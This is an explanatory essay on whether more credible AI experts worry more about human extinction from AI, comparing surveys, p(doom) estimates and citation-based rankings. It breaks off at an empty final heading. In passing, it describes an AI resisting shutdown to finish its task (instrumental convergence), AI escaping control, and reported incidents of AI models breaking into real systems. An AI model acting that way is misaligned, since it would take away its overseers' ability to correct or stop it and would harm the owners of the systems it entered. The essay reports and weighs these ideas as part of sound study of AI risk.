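# Whether more credible AI experts worry more about human extinction

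## The question and the people it is asked about

Extinction risk from AI is the probability that advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans. Researchers, forecasters and company executives have given very different estimates of it. People who argue about these estimates soon argue about the experts who made them, particularly about whether the more credible experts are more worried.

The dispute is plain in an August 2025 exchange on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) had argued in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that humanity will probably survive the century and that altruists should think more about how good the future will be. A commenter, Seth Herd, who works full-time on alignment (the problem of getting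 AI systems to pursue what people want), thought this far too optimistic. "The more people think seriously about this question, the more pessimistic they are," he wrote. Another commenter, Arepo, asked for a citation and said that someone had compared AI experts' stated views with their academic success and found that the more successful ones were, if anything, less concerned about extinction. Herd conceded that he had no clean citation for his claim.

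Both commenters appealed to the better experts but disagreed about who those are. The same disagreement occurs outside the forum. MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* compares experts' answers with their citation counts to show that the sceptics have the stronger credentials. Weiss-Blatt, reviewing the documentary *The AI Doc*, complained that putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she described as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, does not provide balance. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, has made the opposite appeal. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that in 2024 Yudkowsky asked on social media for a conversation in which a well-known scientist would press him on why "credible people like Hinton"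 hold such fears. Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate.

Gowers himself was the scientist Yudkowsky eventually got. He holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but considers himself a layman on this subject. They talked for three hours in January 2025, and the recording never appeared. Gowers suspects his arguments were too elementary to be of interest. He pictures the debate as layers, with the obvious objections at the bottom, the standard replies above them, then the answers to those replies, and so on. Someone who knows only the bottom layer can't tell whether an objection that sounds decisive received a good answer years ago. Gowers has since been reading about the higher layers, and he still doesn't know how worried to be.

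Most people will not do that reading and will instead rely on somebody who knows, as they do with medicines and bridges. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, observes that most non-technical people, including journalists, take a figure like that for an expert estimate because of the person's job title. Shendruk (2026) makes a similar point in *Stop trusting the extinction math*: "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method."

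People can normally judge a forecaster by checking predictions against results. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert prediction is to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting does not fully work when the forecast is about human extinction. People must then rely on indirect signs, such as how often other scientists cite a person, how long the person has studied the problem, and how well the person has predicted other things. A credibility measure is any observable quality that people use to decide whose opinion should count for more.

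### Four groups under one name

The phrase "AI experts" covers at least four kinds of people, and a claim about one kind may not hold for another.

Machine-learning researchers design, train and study AI systems, and publish what they find. They are experts in how such systems work. What far more capable systems would do to the world is a separate question, and a researcher can have a distinguished career without ever studying it.

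AI safety specialists are people whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI. As a group, they have spent the most time on the arguments about extinction. Many chose the work because they already found those arguments persuasive.

Forecasters contribute skill at prediction rather than deep knowledge of the subject. The best known are superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey project, separates superforecasters from "experts", a label that covers computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports on the same panel, lists top AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers among the people whose views it tracks. A single "expert"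 figure from such a panel is therefore an average across several professions.

Staff of leading AI companies can see systems and test results that outsiders can't. They also earn their living from the technology.

The four groups overlap. Hubinger is an AI safety specialist and a company employee, and Hinton was for years both a machine-learning researcher and a Google employee. People outside these groups also have a claim to be heard. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Peter Hall asked computer-security specialists about the fears of Hubinger and his departing colleague Jacob Coxon. The two Anthropic researchers thought recent incidents in which AI models broke into real systems looked like early signs of catastrophe. Some of the security specialists saw the incidents as a faster version of a problem they had been fighting for decades.

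Anyone who defers has to rank these groups, and there is no neutral way to do it. A commenter on MacAskill's post quoted the forecaster Eli Lifland's ranking. Lifland gives most weight to individuals with good general judgement who have spent a lot of time forecasting AI risk, then to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he admits he is biased toward, and then to superforecasters as a whole. He gives little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because he thinks most researchers don't see such forecasting as their job. Ranking people by citation counts would reverse much of this order.

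The choice matters because the estimates are so far apart. People usually state them as a p(doom), an informal term for the probability a person assigns to a disastrous outcome from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collects a dozen. The lowest are from the investor Marc Andreessen, at 0%, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, at less than 0.01%. Hinton gives 10–20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio 20%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives 46%, Yudkowsky more than 95%, and Roman Yampolskiy, also an AI safety researcher, 99.9%. Estimates also vary widely within groups. LeCun and Bengio are both eminent in machine learning, but Bengio's figure is at least two thousand times LeCun's.

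Some of that gap comes from people answering different questions. Grey and Segerie point out that many of the estimates have no time limit. Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure is unusual because it has both a defined outcome and a deadline.

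### Comparing two orderings

Saying that more credible experts worry less means comparing two rankings of the same people, one by credibility and one by concern. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when they match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when you can infer little about a person's place in one ranking from their place in the other.

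Take five invented researchers:

| Researcher | Citations | Years on AI safety | Stated extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 0 | 2% |
| B | 20,000 | 2 | 10% |
| C | 8,000 | 1 | 5% |
| D | 1,000 | 6 | 50% |
| E | 300 | 10 | 20% |

Each of the five people gets two ranks, one by citations, with the most cited first, and one by stated risk, with the most worried first. A comes 1st and 5th, a difference of 4. B comes 2nd and 3rd, C 3rd and 4th, D 4th and 1st, and E 5th and 2nd. The squares of the five differences add up to 16 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 36. Spearman's formula, the usual one, gives the correlation for n people as 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum. The result is 1 − 216/120, or −0.8, which means that concern in this small group tends strongly to fall as citations rise.

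Ranking the same five people, with the same opinions, by years spent on AI safety instead of citations gives the same order as ranking them by concern, except that D and E swap places. S is therefore only 2, and the correlation is 0.9. Herd's and Arepo's claims could both be true of a single population, even though they sound like opposites, because one concerns time spent on the problem and the other academic success.

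The method uses only the order of the answers, so the result would be the same if D said 99% instead of 50%. This helps when people choose their percentages loosely, but not when D means the collapse of civilisation and A means the death of everyone, because the ranking then compares answers to two different questions.

Small group size is another reason for caution. If citations and concern were unrelated, all 120 possible orderings of five people would be equally likely, and 8 of them, or one in fifteen, would give a correlation of −0.8 or lower. One person changing their mind can also change the result a lot. If a convincing rebuttal lowered D's estimate from 50% to 1%, the correlation with citations would go from −0.8 to −0.3.

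Larger samples reduce the role of luck, but they don't remove a selection effect, the distortion that arises when people join the group being studied for reasons related to the opinion being measured. For example, 100 students in a group of 1,000 might worry about extinction from AI. If half of them go into AI safety, along with one in a hundred of the other students, the field will have 59 members, 50 of them worried, even if studying the subject changes nobody's mind. Arepo added that people who examine the case for extinction and reject it have much less reason to publicise their view, so nobody knows how many of them there are. Herd granted that people who find AI dangerous are prone to enter the field, but replied that if they were mistaken, a good number should change their minds after meeting all the arguments for optimism. That is a reasonable test, but it requires a count of the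 people who changed their minds or left, and neither commenter produced one.

Selection can also work in the other direction. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic over his fears, the average level of worry among the company's staff fell slightly.

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a questionnaire differ in opinion from those who do not. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that half of the worried ones reply but only a tenth of the rest. The survey receives 180 answers, 100 of them from worried people, so 56% of respondents are worried, compared with 20% of all the researchers. The effect on a comparison between more and less credible experts depends on who does not reply. If worry makes people more likely to reply to the same degree at every level of seniority, the survey overstates concern at every level but can still rank the levels correctly. If busy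 professors reply only when the topic alarms them, while students reply regardless, the professors will look more worried than they are, which distorts the comparison with students.

### Correlation, cause and evidence

If a large, careful study found a correlation of −0.8 between citations and concern, it would settle whether academic credibility and concern go together, but not what explains the pattern or whether it should make anyone more or less afraid. People arguing about AI experts tend to move from one of these questions to the next without saying so.

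Several explanations would fit this correlation. Highly cited researchers may understand the technology better and see that the danger is small. Or they may have spent their careers on other problems and never got past the most basic layer of the argument. Citations also accumulate with age, so if younger researchers worry more for reasons of their own, the correlation would appear even if neither citations nor knowledge influenced opinion. Herd favoured another explanation. He told Arepo that the link between academic success and lower concern "seems quite right and utterly irrelevant", because in his experience as a career academic, success there comes with perverse incentives.

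Whether he was entitled to do so depends on how an opinion becomes evidence. A person's opinion is evidence about the size of the danger only to the extent that the person would probably think differently if the danger were different. Suppose a highly cited researcher would have a 90% chance of dismissing extinction risk if the danger were small, and a 30% chance if it were large. The researcher's dismissal should then triple the odds that the danger is small. But if the researcher has never looked into the matter and would be 90% likely to dismiss the risk either way, the dismissal leaves the odds unchanged, however many citations the researcher has. Likewise, a safety specialist's pessimism leaves the odds unchanged if the specialist would have entered the field and stayed pessimistic whether or not the danger was real.

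## How concern about extinction is measured

People who survey AI researchers have measured their concern in several ways. Some ask for the probability that AI will cause extinction. Others ask whether researchers agree with a statement about the risks, what worries them most, how much concern each danger on a list deserves, or whether development should slow down. Any of these answers can be reported as how worried the experts are, but one person can seem worried by one measure and less so by another. A claim that more credible experts worry more therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

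### Asking for a probability

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, where Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

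Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes as severe as extinction. The first concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace's team defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question had three versions, and the team randomly assigned one to each respondent. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the deadline.

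| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI having an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 38% on the HLMI question to 51% on the question about control. The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. On the question about future AI advances, the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, so a journalist could truthfully report either figure as what AI researchers think.

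Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is true of the medians, but two results in the table are odd. Respondents gave a higher probability to losing control of AI causing extinction or disempowerment than to AI advances causing it in any way, and they did the same in the 2022 survey. This is inconsistent, because losing control is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause that outcome. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. The HLMI question covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that the powerful AI already exists, so one would expect its mean to be the highest, but it is the lowest by some distance. Respondents may have given lower answers to this question because they had to leave room for good outcomes within a total of 100%.

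None of the four questions is about literal extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the stated probability refers to everyone dying and how much to severe disempowerment or something else as bad. She sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a small part, since several respondents commented on other outcomes. A respondent's probability of extinction can't be higher than their survey answer, and it may be much lower.

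Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, and those alarmed about AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. In the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that most groups they checked responded at similar rates. Women were an exception, replying at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

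Some researchers did stay away because of the content. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. Still, the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought, and they had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about it. Alarmed volunteers therefore probably didn't produce the headline figure, although this doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think.

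The answers have been stable, at least up to 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two of the six venues. Over the next year, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, many researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and the year by which respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The medians on the extinction questions did not change, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome on the HLMI question fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers as a group can evidently expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it.

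Grace ran the survey again in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The 2023 answers are still the benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 language models the question about future AI advances and compared their estimates with those of the 1,321 researchers.

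### Asking what worries people most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, thought that asking for probabilities was a mistake, so they included an open question in their survey instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they took authors' names from AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, invited 99,516 of them at random in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They sorted the 3,718 written answers to the open question by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

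The most common worry, malicious use, made up only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth, at 3.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this proportion was much the same in universities and in industry.

The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided answers into categories. Separate categories covered keeping AI aligned with human values or under control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%). A reader who wanted something closer to Grace's "extinction or disempowerment" might include some of these. Adding all of them to existential risk gives at most 12% of researchers, and less if some answers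 fell into two of the categories.

Grace has criticised the UCL survey's methods, starting with its response rate, which she gives as 4%, compared with 15% for her own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give the UCL rate as 7.6%. Both UCL figures are correct, because the UCL team counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and Grace counts the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. Her own 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, and 14% of the people she contacted reached the last question. In the UCL survey, 5,318 people, or 5.3%, completed it. The UCL response rate was therefore about half of Grace's when counting people who started and just over a third when counting people who finished.

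Grace also objected that the UCL team had not been transparent about how it chose its population, had apparently thrown out a fifth of the completed surveys, and had reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. She was writing before the 2026 paper came out, when the main account of the survey was the team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In the paper, the team answers some of her objections by explaining how it built its list of authors and saying that it kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked the consent box. It also concedes that the people who replied are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but it doesn't estimate how far they differ, and it paid nobody to take part. Grace's survey is therefore better on non-response. But this is unlikely to be the main reason her team found about 40% of researchers at or above a 10% risk while the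 UCL team found 3% naming existential risk, because the two teams measured different things.

The UCL researchers chose an open question because they object in principle to asking AI researchers for the probability of extinction. They think such a question treats respondents as having privileged access to the future, hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science, and fixes in advance which danger is discussed. They note that the organisation behind Grace's survey focuses on existential risk. They also cite work in the sociology of technology which predicts that people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed. Karanam says the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power" but in showing how people in the field see the risks today. Scientific American reported a similar complaint about the framing of Grace's questions.

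The objection that the topic was decided in advance is a good one against anyone who presents the 5% as evidence of what researchers fear most. It is weaker against Grace's own reason for collecting the numbers. She says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to show this is wrong. Whether the guesses have any technical basis is a separate dispute. Her team also asked about more than extinction, and about half of her respondents rated eleven possible dangers, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control. An open question is biased too, because asking for one worry leaves out whatever comes second.

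### One researcher in both surveys

A hypothetical computer-vision researcher might be nearly certain that fake videos will damage elections in the next few years. She might also think there is about a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, probably long after she has retired. When Grace's team asks for a probability, she enters 5%. When the UCL team asks what worries her most, she writes about fake videos, and the coders file her answer under misinformation. Without contradicting herself, she now counts both as one of the many AI researchers who see a real chance of catastrophe and as one of the 97% whose main worry is something other than existential risk.

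If every AI researcher thought as she does, Grace's median would be 5% and the UCL figure for existential risk would be zero. So the UCL result can't show that researchers think extinction is improbable, nor can Grace's show that they worry about it.

The two surveys show the same gap for misinformation. When Grace's team asked how much concern the spread of false information deserves, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme", but under 9% of the UCL team's respondents named it as their one main worry. The lower figure doesn't mean that AI researchers are relaxed about misinformation, because that question allowed only one answer.

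The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose the computer-vision researcher has a colleague who puts the risk at only 1% but thinks about little else, because he can imagine nothing worse. Her stated probability is five times his, but extinction is his main worry and not hers. If she has 30,000 citations and he has 300, the more cited of the two is more concerned on Grace's measure, which uses stated probability, and less concerned on the UCL one, which uses main worry.

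An expert may put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, which is far more harm than fake videos will do. She may still mean the 5%, since people's worries rarely follow this kind of arithmetic, and a near-certain harm next year is easier to fear than an unlikely one in forty years. It is also possible that she had no figure in mind until somebody asked for one, and chose 5% because it seemed small.

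### Percentages and odds

A 2023 experiment gives some support to that second explanation. Karger and colleagues, working for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. According to Grace and colleagues, the answers differed by a factor of almost a million. The AI Impacts FAQ says that the people who gave the tiny numbers had first seen the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

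That procedure changes both the format of the answer and the examples that come before it, so the gap can't be attributed to either alone. It also doesn't show which answers are closer to what people believe. A box for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers between 0 and 100, and even 1% is an enormous risk of extinction. The lightning example encourages lower answers by suggesting that the right answer to a question about unlikely deaths is a very small probability.

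Grace doubts that the effect distorts her results much. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many of her respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers can hardly all be attempts to express a tiny number. She also knows of only one study that has found the effect. These are fair replies to the idea that respondents rounded tiny probabilities badly, but they don't really answer the worry that many respondents had no stable probability in mind.

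Grace's own survey shows signs of that instability. Even people trained in machine learning evidently answer differently depending on how a question is worded. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI arriving within set numbers of years, and combining their answers the same way gave 34 years. The survey also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds nearly the same as doing every task. Respondents collectively gave that an even chance by 2116, almost seventy years after their date for HLMI.

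A wording effect of this kind distorts comparisons between experts less than it distorts the numbers themselves. If the format inflates everyone's answer in the same proportion, rank correlations don't change. But comparisons can mislead if the format affects some people more than others. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training might partly protect AI researchers from the effect. If so, people who work with very small probabilities every day may give lower figures than equally worried people who don't, and this would look like a difference in concern.

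### Ratings, statements and slowing down

Surveys can also ask respondents to rate their concern about a list of dangers without estimating probabilities. For each of the eleven dangers Grace's team listed, more than 30% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Misinformation ranked highest, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control of populations (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). Respondents didn't have to prioritise, since they could rate every item extreme. As Grace and colleagues point out, respondents may be highly concerned about a danger because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

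Researchers can look dismissive of AI risk or alarmed by it, depending on which general statement they are asked about. Grace's team asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 70% of respondents asked about AI safety research said society should give it higher priority. Both views are consistent if researchers think the public worries about the wrong things.

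Optimism doesn't rule out concern either. On the HLMI question, 68% of Grace's respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. Someone can think the benefits balance the risks and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, as long as the outcomes in the other 95% look good enough.

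Support for slowing AI development is a less direct measure of concern about extinction than any of these, because it is an opinion about what to do. In 2023, Grace's team asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Opinion seems to have shifted by 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

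The two questions are too different for their results, 35% and over 50%, to show an increase. Someone could want companies to stop building ever larger frontier models and still hope for faster progress in medical AI. People can also favour a slowdown because of jobs or security, without thinking about extinction.

A group can also be more concerned about existential risk and more in favour of fast development. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than those who don't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). They were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. These are group averages, so the few who named existential risk may not be the ones who want fast development. Even so, anyone who used support for slowing down to measure fear of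 extinction would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

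## Ranking named experts by citations and h-index

Citation counts are the easiest measure of an expert's credibility to get, since databases such as Google Scholar publish them for almost every working scientist. In 2023 the blogger Alfred MacDonald used them to rank a dozen people with known views on the danger from AI. He concluded that the experts with the strongest records think the danger is remote, and he called Yudkowsky's views "objectively fringe". However, the pattern he saw depends on a handful of the people on his list.

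### What the h-index counts

A weakness of raw citation totals is that one famous paper can supply most of a researcher's citations. In 2005, the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index as an alternative in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each.

When a researcher's papers are listed from most to least cited, the h-index is the last position at which a paper has at least as many citations as its position number. A researcher whose six papers have 100, 40, 6, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because the fourth paper has 5 citations but the fifth has only 4. *Towards a Formal, Visual Framework of Emergent Cognitive Development of Scholars* (2017) gives an example of a researcher with the same h-index, who has five papers with 4 citations each and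 a sixth with 1. The first researcher has 156 citations in total, while the second has 21.

Hirsch intended the h-index to limit the effect of a few highly cited papers, which can inflate a person's citation total, particularly when the person was one of many coauthors. *Introducing the H-Index in Telescope Statistics*, which applies the index to observatories, points out that a long tail of uncited papers also makes little difference to it. The index therefore favors people who have steadily produced papers that others found useful.

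Hirsch also expected the h-index to rise roughly in a straight line over a career, so he divided it by the number of years a scientist had been active and called the result m. An m of about 1, such as an h-index of 20 after 20 years, indicates a successful scientist. An m of 2 indicates an outstanding one, found mainly at top universities and laboratories, and an m of 3 indicates someone "truly unique". MacDonald quotes these benchmarks along with rougher ones for the h-index itself, which put a typical associate professor at 6 to 10, a full professor at 12 to 24, and anyone hoping for a Nobel Prize at 35 or more. The figures for professors come from a guide for medical researchers, and Hirsch worked mostly with data on physicists.

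Benchmarks for the h-index depend on the field. According to *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research valid across disciplines*, the ten leading physicists and the ten leading biologists have very different h-indexes, and comparisons are hard even within theoretical physics. An h-index of 30 may be ordinary in one subfield of AI and exceptional in another.

### The twelve people on the list

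MacDonald started with Metafact, a website where experts answer questions from the public. Eleven people had answered the question "Is AI an existential threat to humanity?" He left out one whose expertise was only adjacent to AI. Of the other ten, two chose "extremely unlikely", six "unlikely", one "likely" and one "near certain". He looked up their citations and h-indexes, then added Yudkowsky, for fairness to the worried side, and later LeCun, neither of whom had answered. He assumed Yudkowsky would pick "near certain" and inferred LeCun's view from online posts, and neither assumption is controversial.

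| Expert | Answer on Metafact | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | None; added as unconcerned | 293,633 | 140 |
| Wang | Extremely unlikely | 15,361 | 67 |
| Fahlman | Extremely unlikely | 12,341 | 29 |
| Bundy | Unlikely | 10,049 | 45 |
| Yampolskiy | Near certain | 6,279 | 44 |
| Chella | Unlikely | 3,840 | 32 |
| O'Brien | Unlikely | 2,598 | 23 |
| Nye | Likely | 1,336 | 17 |
| Yudkowsky | None; added as concerned | 1,021 | 13 |
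| Pal | Unlikely | 755 | 10 |
| Montañez | Unlikely | 402 | 11 |
| Hadoux | Unlikely | 246 | 9 |

The ten experts' answers are older than the post and seem to date from between about 2018 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. AI has changed a great deal since then. MacDonald, who mentions GPT-4 and so was writing in 2023 at the earliest, says the experts had answered five years before. That can't be true of all of them, because Yampolskiy's answer is based on a paper he posted in 2020. Jaupi, in *Could Artificial Intelligence Really Wipe Out Humanity?*, was quoting from the thread by February 2022.

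Yingxu Wang, who ranks highest of the ten experts on both citations and h-index, thought AI systems were safe because they run on operating systems that protect users and that the AI systems cannot get into or modify. Scott Fahlman argued that machines would have no wish to take over because, unlike humans, they did not evolve instincts for self-preservation and dominance. Alan Bundy thought the danger came from people trusting machines that are too dumb with jobs beyond their narrow competence, and that such machines threaten individuals but not humanity. Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody has shown that a superintelligent AI can be controlled even in principle, and that full control is impossible.

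Wang's argument is the weakest of the four today. It relies on AI being unable to tamper with the software around it, which is hard to count on after the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems. Bundy expected AI to keep developing as a collection of specialists, like the chess program, self-driving car, quiz program and Go program he cited, each useless at anything else. General-purpose language models don't fit that description. He did think catastrophe was possible in one way, if people were stupid enough to let a dumb machine control weapons of mass destruction.

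Fahlman's argument about motives holds up better today than his remark that current systems recognised patterns and did not plan. But it does not address the standard reply, instrumental convergence, which is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and their own survival. Even without an evolved survival instinct, a machine could resist being switched off because that would stop it finishing its task. Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!", which it can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. This shows that no machine can follow every possible order, which falls well short of showing that nobody can prevent a machine from killing people.

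A reader would give Wang's opinion the most weight of the ten based on the table alone, but probably not based on the arguments alone.

### What "unlikely" and "likely" meant

Metafact's question had no deadline and did not define an existential threat. The two worried experts seem to have been worried about different things. Ben Nye, who worked on learning technology at the University of Southern California, was thinking of weapons. In News Every Hour's *Could artificial intelligence really wipe out humanity?* (2024), a reprint of Jaupi's newspaper story, he describes the accidental or test release of "a weaponized, viral AI" built to kill people or destabilise nations. Yampolskiy was thinking of machines that escape control altogether, and Scribner still reported his estimate as about 99% in September 2026.

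The words on the scale are just as imprecise. The median estimate in Grace's 2023 survey was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. A researcher who gave that estimate would presumably have chosen "unlikely" on Metafact, and MacDonald would have counted them among those who don't see AI as an existential threat.

In October 2025, The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reported the answers of five Australian academics, of whom three said no and two said yes. Aaron Snoswell, who studies AI accountability, said no and attributed whatever risk there is to poor human choices. Niusha Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence, said yes, partly because surveys of machine-learning researchers put the median probability at about 5%, which she called small but not negligible. Seyedali Mirjalili also said yes, but was more afraid of people using AI to destroy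 civilisation than of AI doing it by itself. Snoswell and Mirjalili may therefore disagree less than their answers suggest, since both were concerned mainly with human decisions.

The Metafact answers are still of some use, since an expert who answered "near certain" is plainly more worried than one who answered "extremely unlikely". But MacDonald's count of eight to two depends on the line between "unlikely" and "likely", and experts on either side of that line could have similar fears or very different ones.

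### Checking the ranking

Of the ten experts who answered, two were concerned and eight were not, which makes 16 pairs of one concerned and one unconcerned expert. If the more cited experts worried less, the concerned expert would have fewer citations in most pairs.

Nye has more citations than Pal, Montañez and Hadoux, so he ranks higher in three of his eight pairings. Yampolskiy has more citations than those three and also more than O'Brien and Chella, so he ranks higher in five of his eight. Together they rank higher in 8 of 16 pairings, exactly what one would expect if citations were unrelated to concern. By h-index, Yampolskiy also ranks above Fahlman, whose citations are concentrated in fewer papers, and the total rises to 9 of 16.

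The averages are no more conclusive. The eight unconcerned experts have a mean of 5,699 citations and the two concerned ones a mean of 3,808. This difference seems to support MacDonald, but it depends heavily on Wang, Fahlman and Bundy, who supply most of the unconcerned group's citations, and the group's median is only 3,219. The concerned pair has the higher mean h-index, 30.5 to 28.

Sorting people into two camps throws away some information, because "extremely unlikely" and "unlikely" are different answers. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that works by counting pairs, can use all four grades. For every two people, it asks whether the more concerned one is also the more cited. Ten people make 45 pairs. In 16 of these both people gave the same answer, leaving 29 that can be compared. The more concerned person has more citations in 9 of them and fewer in 20. The version of the statistic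 that allows for ties, called tau-b, divides the difference by the square root of 45 × 29:

(9 − 20) / √(45 × 29) = −0.30

By h-index the split is 12 to 17, and tau-b is −0.14. So the pattern MacDonald described appears weakly by citations and very weakly by h-index. Nearly all of it comes from Wang and Fahlman, who are the most cited of the ten and the only ones who answered "extremely unlikely". One of them is in 16 of the 20 pairs that support MacDonald's conclusion by citations. Among the other eight people, the correlation by citations is positive, at 0.26. Treating Yampolskiy as the outlier and removing him instead gives −0.52, but that excludes half of the worried experts.

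A sample this small is weak evidence in either direction. If citations and concern were unrelated, randomly shuffling the ten answers would give a tau-b at least as far from zero as −0.30 roughly three times in ten. Even the most lopsided outcome would not have been decisive, because there are 45 possible pairs among ten people, so the two concerned experts would fill the bottom two places by chance once in 45 times. With the five people on The Conversation's panel, the chance of the most lopsided outcome would be one in ten.

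The best point in MacDonald's favour is that the two most cited people are also the two most dismissive. By the same arithmetic, this too had a one-in-45 probability of happening by chance. It would be stronger evidence if he had predicted it, because anyone searching a table of ten people for patterns could find one of several that are equally unlikely, such as the two least cited being the most worried or the two with the highest h-indexes being the most dismissive. The pattern also doesn't hold by h-index, where Fahlman ranks only fifth.

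### Adding famous names

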